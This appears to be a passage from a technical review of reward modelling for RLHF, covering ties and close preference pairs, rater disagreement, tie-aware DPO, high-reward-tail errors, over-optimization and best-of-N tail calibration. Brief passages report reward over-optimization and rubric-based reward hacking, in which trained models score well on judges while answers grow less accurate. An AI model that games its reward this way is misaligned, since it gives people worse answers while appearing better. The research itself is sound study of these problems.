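To test whether smaller gaps in quality alone explain the fall in accuracy on better responses, researchers need pairs with the same gap at different levels of quality. Raters' votes can't establish that the gaps are equal, because raters can miss a large difference. Researchers could instead take mediocre and excellent answers to the same questions and make a copy of each with one planted error, equally serious in every case. If raters and reward models catch the error equally often in both groups, the gap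 alone explains the fall in accuracy. If the reward model does worse on the excellent answers, researchers could retrain it on the same number of comparisons but include more excellent pairs. If its accuracy recovered, that would suggest its original training data had too few such pairs. If accuracy stayed low but rose with a more capable reward model, the likelier explanation would be that comparing excellent answers takes finer judgement.

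*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes close to part of this experiment. Its benchmark uses questions whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses sampled for each prompt, all from the same model, and pairs correct responses with incorrect ones. Anyone able to check the answers would see a large gap, yet the best reward model ordered only 69% of the pairs correctly on average, with 79% on mathematics and 59% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy can therefore be low even when the gap is large, which supports the explanation that some comparisons need finer judgement. The evidence is indirect, because one response in each pair was wrong and the responses came from fairly small models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini.

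### Diminishing returns and fresh comparisons

Bai and colleagues inferred from the falling accuracy that reinforcement learning would bring diminishing returns once the policy's scores were high enough. A reward model that can't reliably order the policy's best responses gives it little guidance on how to improve further. The policies in their own training runs did improve, but crowdworkers' preferences among them did not match what the scores predicted.

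Their remedy was to repeat the training cycle with new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Training has pushed that policy towards high scores, so its responses provide the excellent examples that the older data lack.

Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh data helps even when the total amount of data stays the same. They trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons from the early model and another, with identical settings, on the same number drawn equally from all three sets. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Labels on better responses were therefore worth collecting, even though the reward model predicted them less accurately. The result also fits the idea that excellent examples were scarce, but doesn't establish it, because the mixture was also more varied and the experiment compared the final policies rather than accuracy on high-scoring pairs.

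### Training on pairs that divide raters

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, directly tested what reward models learn from disputed pairs. They used a set of comparisons between short summaries, published by OpenAI researchers in 2020. Researchers in that project agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a person and the other from an early model, but only about 65% of the time when both came from the same policy after reinforcement learning. Agreement rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons. Much of the disagreement therefore probably came from oversight rather than settled differences in taste, although discussion can also make people conform.

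Among the pairs with many votes, one split 11 to 11 and another went 22 to 0. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set covering a range of agreement levels, and a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested all four on 1,267 randomly chosen pairs. The model trained on the lowest-agreement pairs learned most slowly and was the least accurate. The model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate.

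The reward models also picked up different qualities. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
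| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The theory predicts the poor result for disputed pairs, since the majority label in a nearly even vote is close to random. The case for deliberately mixing easy and hard pairs is weaker, because the random sample did better than the mixed set on two of the four qualities, and Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the two sets had similar levels of agreement. A split vote may also reflect different tastes rather than a small difference in quality.

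### Similar responses in a 2024 benchmark

Frick and colleagues also tested reward models and AI judges on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena. The responses came from 20 strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The best entry, which combined several AI judges, agreed with raters on 68.6% of all pairs and 68.2% of pairs with similar responses. For the other entries, the two rates differed by about two percentage points at most, and a few entries did slightly better on similar responses.

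This looks like weak evidence against a fall in accuracy, because responses can be similar without being close in quality. The accuracy figures also exclude tie votes, which probably removes many of the closest pairs.

Length may explain some of the remaining accuracy. A baseline that favours the longer response agreed with raters on 61.3% of the similar pairs, a higher share than eight of the trained reward models achieved. Its overall accuracy was 59.8%. A reward model that gets 61% of similar pairs right may therefore have learned little about them beyond which response is longer.

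### Comparisons of newer models

Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each pair of responses to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. The responses came from models available by 2025, and raters often split. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less closely when the responses had comparable overall quality but raters disagreed about them. Even 25 votes reliably identify the better response only when the gap is about 1 or more, so the better response remains unknown for many of these pairs, and there may not be one that everyone would prefer.

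Three smaller studies let raters declare a tie:

- In *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (2025), people compared explanations of whether an AI system had made an image. They agreed on 68.0% of annotations overall, but on 98.3% when both named a winner.
- In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five raters judged 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one rater declared a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, their average kappa was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That corresponds to an agreement rate of roughly 84%.
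- In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. When they did have a preference, an AI judge's ranking matched it 72% of the time.

In the two studies that measured agreement, most disagreements were about whether the difference was large enough to pick a winner, rather than which response was better. Raters agreed closely on winners, but allowing them to declare ties removes many of the hard pairs from that count, so the high agreement doesn't mean that close pairs have become easy to judge.

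The newer data therefore suggest that close pairs are still difficult, but they don't show whether these pairs have become more common, because each study looked at one collection of responses rather than following a model as it improved. Meta's ratings and Anthropic's accuracy figures remain the more direct evidence of change over time.

Developers of the leading models could probably extend that evidence from their own records, but *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) reports that most of them don't disclose their preference pairs. Public datasets are a poor substitute. Djuhera and colleagues scored five of them with an independent reward model, and in four it agreed with the preference label in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, which contained only code, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot. The disagreements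 in the other four could come from nearly identical responses, wrong labels or the reward model's mistakes, and the percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

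## What ties and forced choices contain

Raters may split evenly between two responses because the responses are equally good, because they can't see the difference, because they want different things, or because they have no settled view and pick one only because they have to answer. A single vote looks the same in all four cases, but each case needs a different training label.

| Cause of the even split | Example | How to recognise it | Suitable label |
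|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good | Two correct answers to a factual question | The split remains when raters get more time and better tools | A tie |
| Raters can't see the difference | Two programs, one with a hidden security flaw | Votes move to one side once raters can test the code | None until someone has checked |
| Raters want different things | A full explanation and a two-line answer | Each rater makes the same choice again | The share of raters on each side, or separate labels for separate groups |
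| Raters have no settled view | Two replies to "Hello" | The same rater changes sides | None, or one with little weight |

Treating every even split as a tie would therefore be a mistake. A tie label on the two programs would train the policy to produce the flawed one as readily as the safe one. A tie label on the two explanations would hide that many people clearly prefer one or the other, and that the policy might do better to find out which kind of answer the user wants.

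### Raters who want different things

Publishers of preference datasets usually merge several raters' votes into one label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual votes in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counts a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about the winner and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater on each side considered their choice significantly better, so indifference can't explain those disagreements.

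The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs to identify causes, and a pair could have several. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. Errors in a response, which some raters may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24%, so not all of this disagreement is a matter of taste.

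A developer who trains on the majority's choice loses the minority's view. Training on every vote keeps the proportions, but a single score per response can't represent why the raters split. If 60% of raters want the long answer and 40% want the short one, the best-fitting score margin is about 0.4. The margin would be the same if every rater had the same faint preference for the long answer and so chose it 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues instead trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each response. These models distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones better than standard reward models, which often favoured one response about as strongly in both kinds of pair.

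### Answers made up on the spot

Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data contain many of them. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses, they found 44 cases where one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

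Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people assemble from whatever consideration comes to mind. For example, one person rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Since the researchers looked only at inconsistent cases, these counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

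They also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their answers differed systematically from everyone else's. This difference may arise partly because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Some verdicts may also have flipped because removing any raters leaves fewer votes per prompt, which can change close majorities.

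Both datasets contain ratings of single items, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be easier. They also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces better reward models. An easy first step would be to show raters a small share of pairs twice, with the order of the responses swapped. Raters with no settled view would often change their answer. The check would miss raters who understand "helpful" differently from one another, because each may be consistent.

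### What decides a forced choice

When the difference in quality is below the discrimination threshold, raters can't base their choice on it. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that they then pick each response with equal probability. If so, an ordinary preference dataset contains hidden ties with random labels. Training on each random label pushes the scores of two equal responses apart, but these effects cancel out over many similar pairs unless raters keep choosing based on the same irrelevant feature.

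The evidence that position, length or style decides close comparisons is mostly indirect. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, every rater chose option A more than half the time (52.8% to 70.0%). A bias towards the first option would produce this pattern, but so would a set of pairs in which A was often better. Frick and colleagues' baseline of always picking the longer response did only slightly better on similar responses than overall, and longer answers are sometimes better. Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagree about length, so its effects partly cancel.

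Rating instructions sometimes make style the tiebreaker. In the evaluation in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters put correctness first and consider length, fluency and formatting only when the responses are otherwise tied. This rule is sensible and also allows ties, but as models make fewer mistakes, more of the remaining preferences will be about style.

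An AI judge's choice can be arbitrary even when the judge has correctly recognised a tie. UltraFeedback is a popular dataset whose preference labels come from GPT-4's quality scores. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) give an example in which two responses correctly describe the career of the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois. Both scored 8.5, yet a widely used version of the dataset labels one as preferred. The responses differ mainly in the order of the facts and in a line stating 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently picked a winner where people disagreed, and tended to penalise responses that refused an unsafe request or asked the user to clarify an ambiguous one.

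Forced choices can still contain useful information. In *SAM Audio* (2025), raters scored two audio outputs side by side and also had to choose the one they preferred. Agreement between raters improved, and the evaluation became more sensitive to differences between nearly tied outputs. Random choices would not have raised agreement, but a bias shared by the raters could have.

### A model with ties

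In 1967, the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model by adding a threshold t. A rater perceives the quality gap with some error and declares a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than t:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap − t)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(gap + t))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

When t is 0, ties never occur and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets t to about 1.1, which makes equally good responses tie half the time. The table uses the same value, with A as the better response.

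| Quality gap | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share when raters pick a winner | A's share in the Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 23% | 54% | 52% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 11% | 81% | 73% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% | 94% | 88% |

At a gap of 1, raters who pick a winner when ties are allowed are right 81% of the time, compared with 73% when everyone has to choose. The tie option removes the least reliable choices, which are those where raters perceived the smallest difference.

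Whether a developer should allow ties depends on what raters would do without them. When two responses are equally good, one forced-choice label provides Fisher information of 0.25 about the size of the gap if raters follow whatever slight difference they perceive, but only 0.14 if they flip a coin whenever they would have declared a tie. Allowing ties provides 0.28, which is twice as much as when raters flip coins but little more than when they follow a perceived difference. Letting raters declare a tie and then asking which way they lean provides 0.31 if the leanings are real, and the developer can ignore the leanings if they turn out to be guesses. Meta's raters did something close to this when they chose a response and then marked it "negligibly better / unsure".

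The model assumes that all raters use the same threshold, which is unlikely. Tie rates among the experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and the experts who declared more ties agreed less with the group. One rater can declare a tie where another reports a slight preference, so a developer should estimate t separately for each rater with enough votes.

### What draws mean on Chatbot Arena

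Leaderboards usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally capable, and move their ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this assumption on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 106,000 text conversations, 24,000 searches and 30,000 conversations about images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. When they skipped the updates after draws, predictions improved in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, with an average relative gain of 0.5% to 3%. Draws were still among the results they predicted. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen updates did not help, so having less data doesn't explain the gain.

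The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 queries from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If draws normally make up 35% of votes, a ratio of 1.37 raises their share to about 48%, so voters still pick a winner about half the time on the easiest queries. The likelihood of a draw hardly changed with the difference between the two models' ratings, except in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, where draws were 4% to 11% less likely.

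Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a much stronger connection in Arena votes. The median share of ties was 11.4% among model pairs with at least 200 votes for a winner, and 21.1% among those pairs in which neither model won more than 60% of the decided votes. The two studies may disagree because they cover different ranges of model strength. In the Rao-Kupper example, ties become only slightly less common as the gap grows from 0 to 1, so ratings would predict ties poorly among models that are all fairly close. Many of Lee's pairs were far apart, and in the median pair the stronger model won about 82% of the decided votes.

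Both results fit the idea that a draw depends on the models only through the responses they give. Two models of very different ability can both answer an easy question well, so a draw on such a question is reasonable evidence that the responses are similar in quality, but weak evidence that the models are similar in ability.

### Training on ties

Developers often discard close pairs. Chen and colleagues point out that Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO only on pairs that raters had marked "significantly better" or "better". If later models produce more close pairs, developers who do this will discard a growing share of the labels they pay for.

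Keeping tied pairs without changing the training method can make a model worse. For a translation task, Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher one as the winner. Adding the tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse at translation and, in a similar test, at summarization. Versions of DPO based on tie models could use the extra pairs without this loss. For a tied pair, they push the score margin towards zero, and they don't change the policy if the margin is already zero.

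Guo and colleagues built a similar method with three possible labels, Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization (TODO). They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, of which 0% to 30% were ties, and counted a pair as tied if its two responses had identical quality scores. TODO predicted preferences more accurately than ordinary DPO, even on datasets without ties, so some of its advantage must come from the changed formula for clear preferences.

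Most existing datasets don't mark ties. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates during training how likely each pair is to be a tie, and reduces the update more for likelier ties. On UltraFeedback, this weakened the updates on pairs whose original quality scores were close.

*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, lets judges abstain when they can't tell two responses apart. Policies trained on labels from small AI judges that could abstain did better than policies trained on forced choices from larger models or human experts. The training method also changed to make use of the abstentions, so this result doesn't show that the small judges were better at judging. In the Rao-Kupper example, a judge who guesses on nearly equal pairs instead of declaring ties needs about 1.4 times the sensitivity to provide as much information, which suggests why abstaining could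 matter so much.

The same paper divides ties into "Both-Good" and "Both-Bad". The Bradley-Terry model can't express this distinction because it uses only the difference in reward between the two responses, and any tie calls for a difference of zero. With separate classes, training can make both responses in a good pair more likely and both responses in a bad pair less likely. This requires labels that separate bad pairs from pairs the annotator couldn't judge. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* combines them in a single option, "Both bad / cannot judge", which would not be safe to use for making responses less likely.

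### When a random label is better than a rater's choice

Ties can also train a model to ignore features unrelated to quality. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post by researchers about their ICML paper, describes a test in which a small Llama model recommended hotels. In the training data, the better hotels also tended to share irrelevant details such as street numbers. When the researchers reversed this pattern in the test data, the model chose the better hotel only 64% of the time. They then added training pairs of nearly equal hotels with very different irrelevant details, and picked the winners at random. Accuracy rose to 87% on the reversed data and stayed at 92% on data like the original.

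Random labels work here because a wrong prediction raises the loss more than a right one lowers it. If the model gives one of two equal hotels a margin of 2, its loss is 0.13 when that hotel wins and 2.13 when it loses, an average of 1.13. With a margin of zero, the loss is always 0.69. Training therefore shrinks the margin, and since the hotels are equally good, this means reducing the weight on the irrelevant details.

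This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that adding ties to ordinary DPO is harmful. But they always labelled the higher-scoring response as the winner, and they didn't test what happens when misleading features change. The post argues that asking raters to choose between two nearly equal responses can backfire, because irrelevant features are likely to influence their choice but wouldn't influence a coin flip.

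This advice is safe only if the responses are equal. If raters have overlooked a security flaw in one of two programs, random labels will train the model to ignore the flaw. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this risk by creating the second response from the first, changing only an irrelevant feature. They then train on the ties where the model's margin is largest, since a tie with no margin has no effect. This reduced the model's reliance on irrelevant features about as much as training on randomly chosen ties did, but with fewer pairs. The same selection would be riskier with ties from raters, because a large margin could also reflect a real difference that the raters missed.

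### Measuring how strong a preference is

Developers can ask people how strongly they prefer one response, instead of recording only a tie or a win. They can also look for indirect signs such as decision time, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. But some people read faster than others, and long or complex responses take longer to judge. A decision may also be slow because a large difference is hard to verify, such as an error deep in a proof.

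*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reduces some of these problems by comparing response times only within groups of similar decisions, such as one rater's decisions on texts of similar length. Within each group, it trains the reward model to give larger margins to the pairs that the rater decided faster. In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to match its accuracy or its estimated quality gaps.

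Response time did not work on the real votes in MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times were misleading because raters also had to answer questions about how strong their preference was and why they held it. They tried other signals with the same method and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. Using the raters' stated preference strength (slight or clear) improved accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over the ordinary model, which could be chance. Using the agreement among the four raters improved it by 3.0 points.

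Using rater agreement to measure preference strength is expensive because each pair needs several raters. It also makes divided preferences look weak. If half the raters strongly prefer a long answer and half strongly prefer a short one, the result is recorded as a weak preference.

Stated preference strength contains some information. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3, where raters mark the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. They held out one rater's vote at a time and kept the cases in which all the other raters agreed on a winner. The held-out vote matched the others 96.35% of the time when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and always when it was higher. Only about 120 of 7,165 votes disagreed, so the dataset probably contains few disputed pairs, and the result may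 not hold for data with many. The test also doesn't show whether a strong rating comes from a larger quality gap or from a clearer view of the same gap.

One way to train on these ratings, called ordinal feedback, replaces the usual target of 100% for the preferred response with a lower one. A tie becomes 50%, and "slightly better" might become 70%, which gives a best-fitting margin of about 0.85. The right target depends on the data. Khorasani and colleagues tested a method of this kind on HelpSteer3 with four settings, in which the target for the weakest rating ranged from 57% to 90%. The 90% target worked best, which makes sense because raters in that dataset nearly always agreed, even on weak preferences. Developers with more disputed data could set each target by measuring how often a second rater makes the same choice.

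## Why errors among the best responses matter in training

A reward model makes mistakes on both good and bad responses, but training magnifies its mistakes on high-scoring responses because reinforcement learning reweights responses by the factor exp(score/β). Here β is the strength of the drift penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, so a smaller β lets the policy move further away.

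If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, a response that scores 0.9 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one that scores 0.2. If the reward model overrates both by 0.1, both weights grow by a factor of 2.7. The weaker response usually stays too rare to matter, but the stronger one may become one of the policy's most common answers.

### The high-reward-tail theorem

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out what this means for the high-reward tail, the small share of a policy's possible responses that are its best. They assume that the quality of the starting policy's responses is uniform between 0 and 1. This is true by definition if quality means the share of the starting policy's responses that a response beats. The reward model may put responses in the wrong order, but its scores also cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly. The average quality after training is then

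average quality = ∫ q(s) × exp(s/β) ds / ∫ exp(s/β) ds

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and q(s) is the true quality of the responses that score s. Under these assumptions, the policy drifts equally far whatever the errors are, so the effects of different errors can be compared directly.

With β at 0.1, the top tenth of scores carries about 63% of the weight, and the top half carries more than 99%. The table shows the formula's results for several errors. A policy that ignored the scores would average 0.50.

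| Error in the scores | Average quality, β = 0.1 | Average quality, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Top half in reverse order | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Bottom 60% in reverse order | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Bottom 90% in reverse order | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Best 1% and worst 1% swapped | 0.81 | 0.36 |

An error reduces performance substantially when it gives a top score to a response that is far from the best. When β is 0.1, reversing the order of the top tenth of responses reduces performance by only 0.01, because the worst response in that tenth is still better than 90% of the starting policy's responses. Reversing the top half reduces it by 0.30, because middling responses then get the highest scores.

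The harder training optimizes for reward, the smaller the share of top responses the reward model must order correctly. At β = 0.1, a reward model that orders only the top tenth of responses correctly and reverses the rest achieves 0.64. One that orders the top 40% correctly achieves 0.89, almost as good as a perfect one. At β = 0.01, ordering the top tenth correctly is enough. Zhang and colleagues reach similar conclusions from their own curves, which are close to the best possible once the top 40% is ordered correctly.

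Since quality here is a rank, the theorem doesn't show how much users would notice. Suppose the Bradley-Terry quality of a strong model's responses has a standard deviation of only 0.1. A typical response from the top tenth is then about 0.16 better than the median response, and raters would prefer it only 54% of the time. Mistakes among the best responses matter much more when those responses are clearly better than the policy's ordinary ones.

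### Over-optimization

When the best and worst 1% of responses swap places, optimizing the policy harder by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces its average quality from 0.81 to 0.36. Researchers call this reward over-optimization, where the policy's reward score keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect by using a fixed reward model in place of human raters, so that the "true" score of every response was known. The researchers trained other reward models on its choices and optimized policies against them. As the policies drifted from their starting point, the true score rose and then declined. Penalizing drift raised the policy's score from the reward model it was optimized against, for a given amount of drift, but did not measurably improve the true score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization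 in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, even though they do not use a separate reward model.

More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved this limit on the gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the drift (measured as KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response could answer a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels give no information about other responses, because the proof treats each response's quality as independent. The gain therefore can't exceed the difference in quality between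 the best of those 2pM responses and the average, which grows very slowly with the number of relevant responses. Doubling this limit would require going from 100 relevant responses to about 100 million.

Real reward models also improved slowly in experiments, although they learn from features that responses share and so might have escaped this limit. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and recorded the best true score that each could produce. For the smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so for this model the data support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. The pattern persisted when they added Bradley-Terry noise, which changed about a third of the labels.

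The proof assumes that developers choose the pairs in advance, without any information about quality, so it doesn't cover Bai and colleagues' remedy of collecting new comparisons from the improved policy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on such comparisons slows over-optimization but brings smaller gains with each round.

### Tail calibration

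Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on pairs, which says little about its highest scores. The difference is easiest to see in best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect answers each follow a normal distribution, and correct answers score higher on average. If the scores of incorrect answers vary more, the top score in a large enough sample will usually belong to an incorrect answer. The highest-scoring incorrect answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

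N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.25, the reward model scores the correct answer higher in 73% of correct-incorrect pairs, and the crossover comes at about 3,000 samples. If it is 1.5, accuracy is still 71%, but the crossover comes at about 7 samples. Two reward models with nearly equal pairwise accuracy can therefore fail at very different numbers of samples.

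*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the tail directly by ranking the responses to each prompt by score and calculating the average true quality at each rank. Best-of-N depends almost entirely on the high-score end of this curve. With 64 samples, about half the winners come from the top 1% of scores. Extra samples can lower quality only if the curve turns down, and where it turns down determines how many samples that takes. The paper measures tail calibration as the average quality of the top-scoring responses minus the average quality of all responses. A negative value means a randomly chosen response is better, on average, than a top-scoring one.

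The effect of increasing N depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If the errors are normally distributed with the same spread for all responses, more samples keep helping. If very large errors are fairly common, the highest scores eventually reflect error more than quality, and the selected response is no better on average than a random one. It can be even worse than a random choice if the reward model is least reliable on poor responses. In one set of simulations, this happened even with a reward model that ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

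Such failures were rare on real data. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks from Frick and colleagues' benchmark, with 32 responses per prompt. Only six of the 65 model-task pairs had a negative value in the top eighth of scores, all on a coding task. For three of these, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the success rate by 8 to 17 percentage points compared with picking one at random.

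The researchers predicted which combinations would benefit from a limit on N about equally well using tail calibration (0.98) and pairwise accuracy (0.97), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results don't support replacing pairwise accuracy with tail calibration. Tail calibration's advantage is that it helps developers choose the limit. On the six risky combinations, limiting N raised the success rate by about 9 points. But the tests only separated right answers from wrong ones, so they don't show how well reward models order several correct answers.

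### Refining rubrics on great responses

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model becomes more useful if it learns to tell great responses apart. Their reward came from a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria that an AI judge checks. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then added or changed criteria to separate two responses. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For example, two great answers to a medical question tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging, which only one met.

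The researchers used each set of rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small language model. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version. The first three columns of figures give the trained model's win rate. The last two show how often the rubric matched GPT-4.1's preference between two responses, both from the stronger version (high-reward pairs) or both from the untrained base model (low-reward pairs).

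| Rubric refined on | General | Health | Finance | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

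One great pair raised the win rate 3 to 4 points more than one good pair in each domain, although the advantage was only 0.3 points on a second set of general prompts. Four great pairs raised it further, but the experiment didn't test four good pairs, so part of that gain may come from the extra rounds of refinement. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then got worse. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four diverse pairs declined much later.

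The researchers counted a tie between two rubric scores as a wrong answer, so the initial rubric's accuracy of 40.3% doesn't necessarily mean it did worse than guessing. Good responses often meet the same criteria, so ties are probably common among them. If the rubric were right on 65% of the pairs it separated, ties on 38% of pairs would produce the reported figure. Ties also make the improvement hard to interpret. Accuracy on high-reward pairs rose by 8.9 points with four great pairs, but breaking ties at random on 18% of pairs could raise it as much. The higher win rates are better evidence that the new criteria were useful, because random distinctions would be unlikely to improve the policy.

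GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the final responses. The researchers chose this design so that the training signal and the test would use the same standard, but it means the win rates measure GPT-4.1's preferences. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, provide a partial check. They rose from 0.291 with one good pair to 0.316 with one great pair and 0.351 with four great, diverse pairs.

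But HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it may miss the same flaws that other rubrics miss. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared judges with and without rubrics. Even when a model had been trained with a strong AI judge, judges with rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

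### Are distinct pairs or the best responses more important?

Touvron and colleagues thought that improving Llama 2 depended most on the reward model's accuracy on pairs whose responses clearly differ in quality. The theorem instead emphasizes accuracy among the best responses, which are often close in quality.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate how high a response scores from how wrong that score is. In the worked example with β at 0.1, reversing the top tenth creates many small errors and causes a drop of 0.01. Swapping the best and worst 1% affects far fewer responses but causes a drop of 0.09. Mistakes on distinct pairs therefore do the most damage, as Meta's view implies, but only when the worse response gets a top score. Confusing a bad response with a terrible one does little harm, even though the two may be just as distinct. Meta's accuracy figures for "significantly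 better" pairs don't separate these two cases.

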